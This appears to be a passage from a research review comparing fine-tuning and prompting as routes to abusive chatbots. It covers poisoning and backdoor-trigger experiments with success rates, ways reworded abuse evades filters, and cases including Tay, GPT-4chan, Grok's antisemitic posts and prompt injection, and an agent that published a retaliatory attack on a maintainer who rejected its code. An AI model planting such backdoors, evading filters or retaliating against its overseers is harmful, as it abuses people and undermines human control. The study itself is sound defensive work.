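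The choice of classifier may also have favoured the fine-tuned bot, because the same classifier selected that bot's training comments, picked its most toxic replies and then scored the victims. It detected about 96% of the abuse that the bot injected, compared with 65.9% of the toxic comments from Wikipedia. If it detected the same high share of the abuse that DD-BART learned from the bot, the true toxicity rate for friendly inputs was about 22%, not the 32% that the lower recall implies. Human annotators selected the abusive tweets, so the classifier may have missed more of the abuse that victims learned from them.

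The result is therefore best read as a comparison of two particular bots. Friendly-sounding victims learned more abuse from a small model trained on a quarter of a million real insults than from a larger model given a short prompt. A modern chat model would follow instructions better than GPT-J, but it might refuse instructions to be abusive.

### Hidden triggers and filters

Weeks and colleagues also tried to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen cue. The malicious bot put a rare word into a friendly message and was abusive in its next turn, so that the victim would connect the two. Only fine-tuned bots supplied the abuse in this test, so it does not compare fine-tuning with prompting. It does show which kind of abuse a victim learns best, by comparing a version of the bot that wrote varied insults with one that had learned from only 30,000 Reddit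 exchanges and repeated itself more.

| Victim and type of abuse | With trigger, 10% poisoned | With trigger, 30% poisoned | Without trigger, 30% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DD-BART, varied | 74.8% | 89.6% | 3.3% |
| DD-BART, repetitive | 81.6% | 97.0% | 0.3% |
| BlenderBot, varied | 6.5% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| BlenderBot, repetitive | 70.6% | 99.5% | 0.6% |

Backdoors are easier to plant in text classifiers than in chatbots. In earlier work, backdoors in classifiers had succeeded more than 99% of the time with 10% of the data poisoned. BlenderBot hardly learned the trigger from varied insults, but repetitive insults made it almost certain to respond to the trigger. Repetition also makes the attack easier to detect, because a developer can search the training data for duplicates.

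*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) points out that making a chatbot toxic is not stealthy, because users notice at once. A backdoor avoids much of this problem. The poisoned BlenderBot was abusive in 99.5% of tests with the trigger and 0.6% without it, and its ordinary conversation scored about as well as before.

The researchers then tried to protect the victims. One defence removed toxic examples before training, using either their own classifier or Perspective. Another applied their classifier to the training data and again to the chatbot's replies. A third kept the toxic examples but labelled every reply as toxic or clean during training, then asked for a clean reply when the bot was in use. This method resembles inoculation prompting, but uses a label instead of an instruction.

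They tested each defence against ordinary abuse and against abuse that the attacker had reworded to mislead classifiers. The table gives the results for DD-BART when the fine-tuned bot poisoned 30% of conversations.

| Defence | Friendly inputs: ordinary abuse | Friendly inputs: reworded | Toxic inputs: ordinary abuse | Toxic inputs: reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.98% | 18.74% | 60.52% | 56.80% |
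| Own classifier before training | 0% | 8.00% | 5.86% | 36.72% |
| Perspective before training | 0.04% | 6.04% | 10.86% | 31.00% |
| Own classifier before training and on replies | 0% | 1.70% | 5.42% | 18.24% |
| Toxic and clean labels | 0.08% | 7.26% | 6.62% | 33.52% |

Against ordinary abuse, every defence nearly eliminated toxic replies to friendly users. But the researchers' own classifier had an advantage that a real defender would lack, because it had helped to choose the abuse. When they trained a filter on insults alone, the share of injected abuse it caught fell from about 97% to 70% in DD-BART's data and from 96% to 60% in BlenderBot's. Perspective caught only 17.3% of the abuse at the recommended threshold of 0.9, so the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.5.

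Backdoors were easier to block. Filtering the training data reduced the rate at which DD-BART responded to the trigger from 89.6% to 0.02%, probably because a filter needs to remove only enough examples to break the link between the trigger and the abuse. But when the attacker reworded the abuse, the rate after filtering was still 46.6%. Checking the replies as well reduced it to 13.4%.

Weeks and colleagues tested the defences only against the fine-tuned bots, so their results don't show whether prompted abuse is easier or harder to filter.

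### Harassment over several turns

*Echoes of Human Malice in Agents* (Padhi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models before and after fine-tuning, which avoided the main weakness of the earlier comparison. The models were the open-weight Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the closed-weight Gemini 2.0 Flash. In each test, one agent played a harasser and another played the victim for up to ten turns.

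They chained three language models together to turn real harassing posts from Twitter and Instagram into about 14,000 invented conversations. They used some of these for the opening messages, and others either as fine-tuning data or as abusive "memory", meaning past dialogue placed in the harasser's system prompt.

The simplest prompt gave the harasser only a role and a goal. Other versions added the memory, told the harasser to think step by step, or had it plan each message and reflect on the likely effect. A language-model judge checked every turn for eight kinds of harassment and for refusals. The table shows the attack success rates.

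| Prompt | Llama, not tuned | Llama, tuned | Gemini, not tuned | Gemini, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role and goal only | 63.8% | 96.9% | 39.4% | 99.4% |
| With abusive memory | 64.2% | 96.0% | 99.6% | 94.6% |
| With step-by-step thinking | 57.3% | 96.3% | 81.4% | 99.4% |
| With planning and reflection | 61.1% | 95.8% | 98.5% | 99.3% |

The effect of fine-tuning on Gemini depended on the prompt. It raised the success rate by 60 percentage points when Gemini had just a role and a goal, but the untuned version did better than the tuned one when Gemini had abusive memory. Padhi and colleagues summarise the Gemini results as 99.3% with tuning and 98.5% without. These figures come only from the prompt with planning and reflection.

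Fine-tuning also reduced refusals. For Llama, the refusal rate fell from between 11% and 13% to little more than 1%. For Gemini, it fell from between 8% and 26% to about 5%. (The abstract gives 1–2% for both models, which does not match the detailed Gemini results.)

The success rates for untuned Llama may be too high. Each conversation opened with a message from the prepared collection, and the judge found an insult in the first turn of about 41% of Llama's conversations under all four prompts. Such close agreement suggests that it was scoring the same borrowed openings each time. Later turns give a better idea of what the models did themselves. These are the shares of conversations with an insult in the fifth turn:

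| Prompt | Llama, not tuned | Llama, tuned | Gemini, not tuned | Gemini, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role and goal only | 12.9% | 63.7% | 10.8% | 51.4% |
| With abusive memory | 12.9% | 68.4% | 73.2% | 41.8% |

On this measure, fine-tuning made a bigger difference to Llama than the overall success rates suggest. Untuned Llama had mostly stopped insulting the victim by the fifth turn, while the fine-tuned version continued. Untuned Gemini with abusive memory insulted the victim more persistently than fine-tuned Gemini did, which fits Nudo and colleagues' finding that Gemini 2.0 Flash exaggerated the hostility in a user's past posts.

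Llama's results with and without the memory were nearly identical in every category of harassment. Llama may not have used the memory, or the memory may not have worked as intended in that part of the experiment.

Fine-tuning and prompting also produced different kinds of abuse. Fine-tuned Llama attacked the victim's race, culture or sexuality in 25% to 41% of conversations, compared with 8% to 9% before tuning. Gemini mocked the victim's intelligence in 53% of conversations when it had abusive memory and in 65% when it planned and reflected, but in only 15% to 29% after fine-tuning. Overall success rates don't show these differences, which would matter to a victim.

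The experiment probably favours fine-tuning somewhat, because the tuned harasser was trained on conversations from the same chain of models that produced the test openings. The victim was also a program, which could not block the harasser, report it or leave.

### Writing hateful text to train moderation tools

Developers of moderation tools sometimes need more toxic examples than they can collect, and language models can write them. *ToxiLab* (2024) compared prompting and fine-tuning as ways to generate these examples. It first prompted six families of open-weight models and counted how many outputs were valid examples of the kind requested.

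Mistral-7B and Vicuna-13B produced valid examples of hate speech at least 85% of the time. Both sizes of Llama-2 and the 7-billion-parameter Bloom model succeeded at most 10% of the time, Falcon-7B at most 30%, and Gemma-7B refused altogether. The models that did badly on hate speech did much better with hostile political content. The larger Llama-2 model, for example, produced valid political examples at least 85% of the time. *ToxiLab* attributes the failures on hate speech to safety training, and changing the prompts helped little. However, some failures may have been due to poor writing, because the success rate also counts badly written examples as failures.

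The researchers then fine-tuned Mistral with LoRA and had it write new examples. To judge the examples, they trained a small classifier on them and measured its F1 score on 2,500 test texts. The classifier scored 0.608 when trained on hate speech from the prompted Mistral. Fine-tuning Mistral on hate speech alone made its examples less useful, with scores between 0.540 and 0.590. Fine-tuning on a mixture of hate speech, sexual content and violence raised the score to 0.672.

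For sexual content, the score rose from 0.534 with prompting to 0.755 with fine-tuning on sexual content alone and 0.835 with fine-tuning on the mixture. For violence, the mixture brought almost no improvement (0.713, compared with 0.700). *ToxiLab* concludes that fine-tuned models consistently did better than prompted ones, but its results for hate speech contradict this.

Overfitting may explain the poor results from training on hate speech alone. Fine-tuned models sometimes repeated the same insult word for word, and some of their output was garbled. In one example, the model wrote that it would like to insult the reader but had to stay polite. *ToxiLab*, however, describes the prompted examples as often blunt and the tuned ones as more subtle and varied.

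These scores measure how much a classifier learns from the text, so they are weak evidence of how much the text would hurt someone. *ToxiLab* also reports fine-tuning results only for Mistral, which rarely failed to write hate speech when prompted, so fine-tuning had few refusals to remove. Fine-tuning would probably have made more difference to Gemma or Llama-2.

### Sounding like a real person

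An abusive bot that poses as a person also has to write like one. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, tested how prompting and fine-tuning affect this. Nine open-weight models wrote one-sentence replies in the style of about 800 users of X, Bluesky and Reddit's politics forum. (The Bluesky "users" were groups of similar accounts.)

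The researchers began with a plain request for a reply, then added, one at a time, a description of the user, ten of the user's past replies, and earlier posts on related subjects. Last, they fine-tuned the model. At each step, they trained a classifier to distinguish the model's replies from human ones. An accuracy of 50% would be no better than guessing.

When the models were given only a description of the user, the classifier could tell their replies from human ones with at least 85% accuracy. Adding past replies lowered its accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points, and adding related posts lowered it by another 2 to 10. The description made almost no difference. Fine-tuning made some instruction-trained models harder to detect, but it made several base models easier to detect. When the researchers generated 20 replies and chose the most human-looking one, the classifier was still right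 roughly 70% to 80% of the time.

A second classifier used simple features such as word length, emojis and sentiment to detect machine writing, and the toxicity score was among its most useful clues on all three platforms. On X and Reddit, toxicity became more important after the researchers improved the prompts and, for some models, added fine-tuning. Importance is relative, however, and other clues, such as hashtags, had become less useful, so the gap in toxicity did not necessarily grow. The analysis also does not show whether the models were too hostile or too mild. Nudo and colleagues found examples of both among models that imitated users on X.

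The set-ups that imitated users' style best were the hardest to detect, but their replies were less similar in meaning to what the users had really written. On a scale where 1 means identical, typical similarity fell from 0.34 to 0.28 on Bluesky and from 0.25 to 0.20 on Reddit.

Fine-tuning looks much more effective in *When Detection Fails*, by Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025). They fine-tuned two GPT-4o models and two small Llama models on 800 or 2,000 ordinary tweets, then had them write posts on divisive subjects such as abortion and Brexit. When 250 people tried to tell posts by the fine-tuned GPT-4o from human ones, they were right only 54% of the time.

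Their analysis also compared each model's use of offensive language with that of human writers, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no difference. GPT-4o used slightly less offensive language than people did (−0.11), and fine-tuning nearly removed the difference (0.02). Fine-tuning also nearly eliminated GPT-4o's overuse of emojis, reducing that score from 0.92 to 0.05. The training tweets covered random topics and had not been chosen for abuse, so ordinary posts were enough to teach the model to use about as much offensive language as people do.

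The two studies can be reconciled. Dawkins and colleagues compared fine-tuning with prompts that gave the model little more than a topic and a stance, or a single tweet. Pagan and colleagues fine-tuned their models only after filling the prompt with a user's own writing, so fine-tuning had less to add. The models and tests also differed, but a reasonable reading is that real examples make a bot sound human, whether they appear in the prompt or the training data. Neither study set out to produce abusive text.

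### Staying in character

A model prompted to play a character can slip out of it under pressure in a conversation. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, tested whether fine-tuning makes a character more stable. They trained three small instruction-following models to take on 11 characters, including a sarcastic assistant and a saboteur who hides malice in helpful-sounding advice. They based each character on about ten first-person statements about its personality. The models learned first from in-character answers, then from text in which they described themselves or talked to a copy of themselves.

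The researchers compared these models with ones given a character only by a system prompt or activation steering, and used adversarial prompts to try to break the role-play. The trained models stayed in character better, and their answers were more coherent and less exaggerated. Performance on standard tests of ability hardly changed.

Training also changed which traits the models chose to express. Maiya and colleagues offered them pairs of traits, such as pedantic or supportive, and a judge inferred from each answer which one the model had picked. The three models' rankings of about 150 traits had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the same characters. After training, the saboteur chose to be argumentative more often and remorseful less often.

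The experiment suggests that fine-tuning can make a hostile manner the model's default, whereas a prompted model may stop playing the role when someone challenges it. However, none of the 11 characters was openly abusive, so the experiment does not show that a model fine-tuned to bully would be as stable as they were.

### The two routes side by side

The table compares the routes on six points. The last column separates experimental results from inferences.

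| | Fine-tuning | Prompting | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Needs suitable examples and some technical work, though online services do much of it | Needs only written instructions | Evidence: Weeks and colleagues found prompting easier. Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned models for between 3 cents and $26 each. |
| Access | Needs the model's weights or a fine-tuning service | Works with any model that accepts instructions, unless it refuses | Evidence on refusals: *ToxiLab*. The rest follows from how the methods work. |
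| Reliability | From about 40% of replies in an old, small model to 95–99% of conversations in newer ones | From 39% to almost 100% of conversations with the same model, depending on the prompt | Evidence from few models: Weeks and colleagues and Padhi and colleagues. The two studies measured different things. |
| Persistence | Continues without instructions and resists attempts to break the character | Ends when the prompt is removed, and may lapse earlier | Evidence for characters that were not openly abusive: Maiya and colleagues. No study here tested hundreds of turns. |
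| Fit to context | Mixed effects when the prompt already contains real examples | Improves with a user's past replies and related posts | Evidence for ordinary replies: Pagan and colleagues. For abuse, this is an inference. |
| Traceability | A private copy leaves no record with a provider, but a hosted service receives the training data. People struggle to recognise the posts as machine-written. | A hosted service receives every prompt. A model on the user's own computer leaves no such record. | Evidence on recognition: Dawkins and colleagues. The points about records are inferences, and none of these studies tried to trace an operator. |

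## Toxic chatbots released in public: the recorded cases

Public cases lack experimental controls because nobody runs an unaltered copy of the bot alongside the abusive one. Companies also seldom publish the prompts, training data and logs needed to find out what went wrong. Most explanations therefore come from the operator, who has an interest in protecting its reputation.

### Tay, March 2016

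Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. It designed the bot to imitate the style of a 19-year-old American woman and to learn from the people who talked to it. Some users sent it racist and sexist messages, and within hours it was posting similar ones to other people. Microsoft suspended the account after 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets. Two days after the launch, the company apologised and blamed a coordinated attack by users who had exploited a vulnerability.

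Many of Tay's offensive tweets came from a "repeat after me" function, which let users dictate sentences for the bot to post. This is closer to prompting than to training, because the bot can repeat a sentence without learning anything, so the usual description of Tay as a bot that learned hatred from its users is incomplete. Repetition doesn't explain other tweets, such as Tay's answer that the Holocaust was made up when someone asked whether it had happened. Tay therefore belongs under both training and prompting, but Microsoft revealed too little to show how much came from learning, or even whether it had built the repeat function on purpose.

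Microsoft had foreseen some of the trouble. Tay gave safe, prepared answers on a few contentious subjects, such as the death of Eric Garner at the hands of New York police. Microsoft had also run Xiaoice, a similar bot in China, which had held more than 40 million conversations since late 2014, apparently without a major incident. But Xiaoice served a different public on a different network, and its record turned out to be a poor guide to what hostile users on Twitter would do. Weeks and colleagues later reproduced the part of the failure that came from learning under controlled conditions, using other bots as the hostile users.

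Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online on 30 March during a test. Tay posted about drugs, then got stuck repeating one sentence several times a second to more than 200,000 followers. Microsoft took it down again and released a successor, Zo, in December.

### GPT-4chan, June 2022

The clearest public example of a chatbot made toxic by fine-tuning is one that Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher who makes YouTube videos, built to be abusive. He fine-tuned GPT-J, the base model that Weeks and colleagues later prompted to be rude, on posts from /pol/, 4chan's politics board. The posts came from a public collection of about 134 million, covering roughly three and a half years. GPT-J had no safety training to undo, so fine-tuning only had to make it much more likely to imitate one kind of writer than any other.

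Kilcher then let the model post on /pol/ without telling anyone there. By his count, his bots wrote about 15,000 posts in one day, more than a tenth of the board's traffic, and about 30,000 over several days. The bots insulted people, spread conspiracy theories and joined arguments, and most users thought they were human.

Some users became suspicious, though mostly not because of the language, which revealed little on a board where abuse is normal. The board shows a flag for each poster's country, and the bots connected through a server in the Seychelles. A single visitor from such a small country who posted at all hours stood out. Many of the bots' replies were also empty, probably because 4chan users often post a picture without words and the training data contained only the text.

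Kilcher also put the model on Hugging Face, where anyone could download it. Researchers objected to both the release and the experiment. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a medical AI researcher in Adelaide, argued that no ethics board would have approved a test on people who did not know about it. Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford organised a statement condemning the deployment, and more than 300 people signed it.

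Kilcher called the project a prank. He said that his bots were mild by the standards of the board, that he had limited how long they ran, and that his critics could not point to anyone the model had harmed. He also noted that the model beat GPT-J on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, though this probably reflects the limits of the test more than the truthfulness of 4chan. His defence is reasonable for /pol/, where readers would have met similar abuse anyway. But it does not address the objection about consent or the release of the downloadable model, which people could have used on a forum for teenagers or in messages to one victim.

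Hugging Face first restricted access to the model and then disabled it. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, publicly criticised the decision to let the model post on 4chan. Hugging Face could not recall the copies people had already downloaded.

### Grok, July 2025

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Users of Musk's social network, X, can ask it to reply in a public thread. The posts in the thread become part of the prompt, and a toxic reply reaches far more people than just the user who asked for it.

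Earlier, in February 2025, users discovered that a change to Grok's system prompt had stopped it from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. xAI blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. In May, Grok answered unrelated questions with claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa, and xAI again blamed a rogue employee. Grok also engaged in Holocaust denial that month.

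On 4 July Musk announced that Grok had improved significantly. Four days later, as TIME reported in *Elon Musk’s AI Company Apologizes Over Chatbot Grok’s ‘Horrific’ Antisemitic Posts* (2025), an account named Cindy Steinberg shared a post that called children killed in the Texas floods "future fascists". A user asked Grok which 20th-century historical figure would be best suited to deal with such posts. Grok named Adolf Hitler, and in later replies it treated the surname Steinberg as part of a pattern of Jewish hostility to white people. In other posts it called itself "MechaHitler". The Steinberg account appears to have been fake, and a real Cindy Steinberg, who works for a chronic pain charity, had to explain publicly that she had not made the comments.

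xAI paused Grok's replies that evening and published an explanation late on 11 July, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, the company had changed code that prepares the input for Grok's replies on X. The change brought back old instructions and stayed live for 16 hours. xAI's engineers then altered the instructions piece by piece and found three that had caused the behaviour. One told Grok to be blunt and not to fear offending people who were politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering. The third asked for engaging, human-sounding replies. Together they led Grok to put engagement ahead of its other principles and to amplify any hate speech already in the thread.

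An instruction to match the tone of a thread makes other people's hostile posts an example for the model to follow, which is consistent with the results of *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*. The public exchanges in @GrokSet show the same copying of hostile users.

### What remains disputed about July 2025

xAI insisted that the fault was independent of the underlying language model. Musk contradicted this almost at once. On 12 July he wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix Grok's behaviour through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", as quoted by Maginative (2025). He was complaining about left-wing answers as well as "MechaHitler", and he had made the same complaint about training data in June, before the incident.

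Both explanations may be right. If xAI's timeline is correct, the model was the same before and after the change, so the instructions set off the behaviour. But none of the three instructions mentions Jews or Hitler, so the model must have got that material from its training or from the threads it read. PolitiFact points out that xAI trained Grok partly on posts from X. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, made a similar argument in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). He said that language models learn from unfiltered internet text, and that the new instructions seem to have made Grok more likely to reproduce the toxic part. The case is best classed as prompting by the operator, with training as a contributing cause that nobody outside xAI can measure.

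There is also some doubt about which instructions caused the posts. xAI publishes Grok's system prompts, and the early July version instructed Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased. It also instructed Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" views that it could substantiate (Fortune, 2025). NPR reports that xAI removed an instruction from the system prompt on 8 July, the day of the posts. Three days later, however, the company blamed different wording, from the old code. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that the line about offending people does not appear in the published history of prompts. xAI's account could still be true, because old code could have bypassed the published version. But outsiders could not check the account, and the published prompts were not a complete record of Grok's instructions.

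Musk's further explanation was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. The question about historical figures was certainly leading, but Engadget notes that some of the Nazi references appeared without any user asking for them, which manipulation can't explain.

*The New York Times* tested how much Grok's instructions could change its answers by asking it similar political questions at different times. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions by 11 July, but Grok still leaned left on social subjects such as abortion. The tests measured political leaning, not abuse, but they show that a prompt changed some of a deployed model's answers quickly and with little effort, while its training still determined others.

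xAI called the July failure an isolated incident, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior*. The particular piece of code may have been. Still, this was the third time in six months that a change to Grok's instructions had embarrassed the company, if its own explanations for February and May are correct, and the common factor was that a small edit could go live on a large platform without anyone catching its effects.

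### How governments reacted

Turkey acted first. On 9 July the Ankara chief prosecutor's office announced an investigation into replies by Grok that insulted President Erdoğan, the republic's founder Atatürk and religious values. Such insults are crimes in Turkey, with sentences of up to four years. The same day a court blocked some of Grok's posts. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) identifies the court as Ankara's 7th Criminal Judgeship of Peace.

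Some reports overstated this as a ban on the chatbot. The law professor Yaman Akdeniz said in Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) that the authorities had identified about 50 posts, and a minister said that Turkey had not blocked Grok as a whole but would if necessary. Critics of the Turkish government say that it often uses these laws against dissent. A law against insulting a president also covers mockery that does its target little harm, so the blocked posts were not all toxic in the sense of the experiments.

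Poland objected to Grok's offensive comments about its politicians, including Prime Minister Donald Tusk. Its digital minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, told a radio station that freedom of speech "belongs to humans, not to artificial intelligence", according to Wlodarczak-Semczuk (2025), in *Poland to report Musk's chatbot Grok to EU for offensive comments*. He wanted the European Commission to investigate and possibly fine X. Agence Europe's *Poland officially asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic posts* describes his letter to the Commission, which also asked it to take all necessary measures to prevent further violations of EU citizens' rights.

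Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replied that the Commission took the concerns extremely seriously, according to Anadolu Agency's *DOSYA* (2026), a collection of reports on Grok. The page is dated 19 August 2026, but its reports describe events of July 2025, including Poland's letter and the resignation of X's chief executive, so it is not evidence of a second wave of posts a year later. One report adds that Grok had avoided swearing and insults before the update, which suggests that the Turkish and antisemitic posts had a common cause.

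The Commission moved slowly after that. On 19 September 2025 it sent X a request for information that included questions about the antisemitic posts (IT-Online). It opened a formal investigation on 26 January 2026, but by then Grok had caused a larger scandal by undressing people in photographs. In *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission mentions manipulated sexual images and the spread of illegal content in general, but not the posts about Hitler. It also asks whether X assessed the risks before adding Grok to its service. In December 2026, Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* still described the investigation as a test of whether Europe could enforce its existing rules.

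### Grok's later episodes

In November 2025 Grok posted in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz had been used for disinfection, a standard claim of Holocaust deniers. The post drew a million views while it was still online, according to The Times of Israel's *French authorities probing Grok AI over ‘Holocaust-denying comments’*. Paris prosecutors added it to an existing investigation of X and said they would analyse how the chatbot works. Grok later posted that the claim was wrong and cited the evidence for the murders. French investigators searched X's Paris offices in February 2026, and prosecutors summoned employees to appear as witnesses in April, according to DW. These reports include no public explanation of the technical cause, so the case can't be classed.

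Users asked for most of the abusive posts that Grok made in 2026. In early March, people on X began to request "vulgar" comments with nothing held back. Sky Sports' *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government* (Harris, 2026) reports that a Sky News analysis of Grok's public replies found profane attacks on Islam and Hinduism. Other users asked for abuse of rival football clubs. Grok blamed Liverpool's supporters for the Hillsborough disaster of 1989, which killed 97 of them, although inquests found in 2016 that the victims were unlawfully killed. It also blamed Rangers for the Ibrox stadium disaster of 1971, after a request from an account in the colours of the club's rival, Celtic. Liverpool and Manchester United complained to X, the article reports, about posts on Hillsborough, the Munich air disaster of 1958 and the death of the Liverpool player Diogo Jota.

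The British government called the posts sickening and irresponsible. X deleted the ones Sky News had reported but announced no general change. Some requests for vulgarity went unanswered, which may mean xAI had blocked certain words. Such a block would be a weak defence, since users can rephrase their requests.

When people protested, Grok generated replies defending the posts. According to one reply, abuse of Liverpool fans was not hate speech under British law because supporters of a football club are not a protected group. This fits the usual definitions of hate speech, but it does not excuse the posts about Islam and Hinduism. British prosecutors have also brought cases against fans who mocked the Hillsborough dead.

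On 10 March a user asked in German for a vulgar "roast" of Karin Keller-Sutter, the Swiss finance minister, and Grok supplied one full of expletives. She filed a criminal complaint for defamation and insult, according to a spokesperson cited in Reuters' *Swiss finance minister sues for defamation over Grok-created post* (2026). Bloomberg's *Swiss Finance Minister Sues Over Grok’s Sexist Outburst* reports that she filed it against persons unknown, because the user was known only by an online name, and that she also asked the prosecutor to consider whether X was responsible. Prosecutors in Bern have opened an investigation, according to Swissinfo's *Criminal investigation launched after Swiss minister’s chatbot misogyny complaint*. Unlike the Tay and GPT-4chan cases, the complaint raises the question of who is responsible when one person requests an insult, a company's model writes it, and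 that company's sister network publishes it.

All these users prompted in the simplest way, with an open request. When Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4 in 2023, it at least refused to insult an identifiable group, but Grok did not reliably refuse to do this in March 2026.

In August 2026, Grok posted a false accusation that Musk watched sexual abuse of children, and then a call to kill him. Users got Grok to repeat these statements by writing them in their own X profiles, according to InternetUA's *Grok звинуватив Ілона Маска у педофілії та закликав його вбити* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on a report by the magazine *Futurism*. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants* (2026) also traces the posts to the profiles. This is prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material that a model reads for information, and the model acts on it or repeats it. Grok could already look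 up profiles in 2025, according to a system prompt that Willison reproduced.

Grok itself supplied the label "prompt injection", according to the title of IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026). A chatbot's explanation of its own failure is weak evidence, because the model has no record of the computation that produced an earlier post and writes whatever explanation seems probable in context. In this case, the users' profiles support Grok's explanation. Grok's July 2025 posts about a "bug" are also weak evidence, since they mostly repeated what xAI had announced.

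### Chatbots turned against one person

In the week of the "MechaHitler" posts, users also asked Grok about Will Stancil, a political analyst in Minnesota. It responded with violent rape fantasies about him and instructions for picking the lock on his front door, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Minnesota political analyst Will Stancil faces disturbing threats from X chatbot Grok* (2025). A gunman had killed a Minnesota lawmaker weeks earlier. Stancil considered suing X. Users wrote the requests, but xAI's instructions that week had probably made Grok more likely to comply.

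A chatbot can do serious harm without being rude to anyone, as the case of James Florence shows. Florence, a 36-year-old Massachusetts man, agreed in early 2025 to plead guilty to federal cyberstalking charges after harassing a university professor for about seven years. His methods included creating chatbots that impersonated her on CrushOn.ai and JanitorAI, websites where users design their own chatbot characters. According to the court documents, he gave the bots her home address, date of birth and family details, and instructed them to hold sexual conversations and invite strangers to her house.

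Florence wrote descriptions of a character, which the websites passed to a model as a prompt, so he needed no training data or access to the model's weights. The people who chatted with these bots probably found them friendly, and a toxicity classifier that scored each reply by itself might have flagged little beyond the sexual content. The conversations were dangerous because the woman and the address were real. She took no part in them, so she could not have reported them as they happened. Prosecutors established who had made the bots, so less is in dispute than in the other cases, but the number of people who talked to the bots is not public.

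In February 2026 a software agent using the name MJ Rathbun published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh by name. A software agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts, had closed a code contribution from the agent. The project requires a person to take responsibility for contributions. The agent then looked up Shambaugh's past work and wrote the post, which accused him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting his own territory. It later posted an apology.

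Shambaugh described the affair on his website as an attempt to make him give way by damaging his reputation. The post about him contained none of the slurs or threats that most toxicity classifiers look for. It could harm him because it targeted him in particular, and because an employer or another program might find it in a search and believe it.

The agent's operator came forward anonymously some days later and said that they had neither ordered the post nor read it before it appeared. They also released the agent's personality file, which contained instructions to hold strong opinions and not to back down when it thought it was right, but none to make personal attacks. If the operator's account is true, a combative persona and the freedom to search and publish were enough to produce the post. But the operator had an obvious reason to play down their own part, and nobody else can confirm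 what they told the agent. The known facts suggest that prompting caused the behavior, and there is no sign that anyone had fine-tuned the model on abuse.

### What the cases can and cannot show

Both fine-tuning and prompting have produced toxic chatbots outside the laboratory. GPT-4chan shows that one person with a public data set could fine-tune a model to pass as a regular on a hateful forum. The Grok posts of July 2025 show that a few lines of instructions can make a widely used chatbot abusive within a day, although how much its training contributed is unknown. In the 2026 cases, users could often get the same result just by asking.

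No operator has published both the number of toxic replies and the total number of replies, so the rate of abuse cannot be calculated for any of these cases.

| Case | Main route | How it became known | What anyone counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Learning from users, and repetition on request | Public posts | More than 96,000 tweets, but not how many were abusive |
| GPT-4chan, 2022 | Fine-tuning | Its maker's video | About 30,000 posts, but not how many were abusive |
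| Grok, July 2025 | Operator's instructions, with a disputed role for training | Public posts | About 50 posts cited in Turkey, and no worldwide total |
| Florence, 2025 | Characters written by a stalker | Criminal case | No public count of conversations |
| Grok, 2026 | Users' requests and planted text | Public posts and complaints | Single examples |
| Shambaugh, 2026 | Personality file for an agent | The victim's own account | One article |

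The examples are weak evidence of how often a chatbot was offensive. If journalists had collected 100 offensive tweets from Tay, for instance, those would have been about 0.1% of everything it posted. The true share of offensive tweets could have been many times higher, because journalists would not have seen them all and Microsoft soon began deleting them.

AI incident databases have the same problem because they depend on the same press reports. The AI Incident Database's entry for the Swiss case lists several articles about a single post, so counting articles would count that post repeatedly. The OECD's *AI Chatbot Grok Generates Offensive and Harmful Content About Football Tragedies* (2026), an entry in a similar monitor with a machine-written summary, groups posts about several disasters and at least one individual into one incident. A rise in such entries could mean more abuse, more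 journalists looking for it, or a change in how the monitor groups events.

Press coverage also favours abuse that happens in public or that someone can publicise. Grok answers in public, where anyone can take a screenshot, whereas most other chatbots talk to one person at a time. Its dominance in the record therefore does not prove that it is abusive more often than its competitors, although xAI's instructions clearly contributed to its abusive replies in July 2025. GPT-4chan became widely known because Kilcher made a video about it. Keller-Sutter had a ministry to speak for her and Shambaugh had a website with readers, but a schoolchild whom classmates torment with a private bot has neither. Abuse by a bot that passes for human may never be recorded as a chatbot case.

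## Toxic models and characters open to the public, and the rules on them

Several teams have tried to count the abusive bots that are publicly available, because recorded cases cannot show how many there are. The teams looked either for models altered to rarely refuse or for characters that users have written for others to talk to. Their counts measure how many bots are available, and are much weaker evidence of how much people use them.

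### Models with their refusals removed

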